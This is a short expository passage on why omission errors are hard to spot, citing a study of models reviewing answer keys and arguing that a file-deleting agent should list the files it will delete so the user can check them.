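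Omissions are particularly easy to miss. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys and had models review the keys, the models found wrong additions six to seven times as often as missing items. People have a similar difficulty, because they can't see an item that isn't there. A user who reads a list of drafts to delete can spot a file they want to keep, but probably won't notice an old draft that the agent forgot. That mistake is easy to fix later. But if the request is to keep certain drafts and delete everything else, a list of the files to keep makes the dangerous error hard to notice, because the agent will delete any file missing from the list. The agent should show the user the files it is about to delete, however the user phrased the request.
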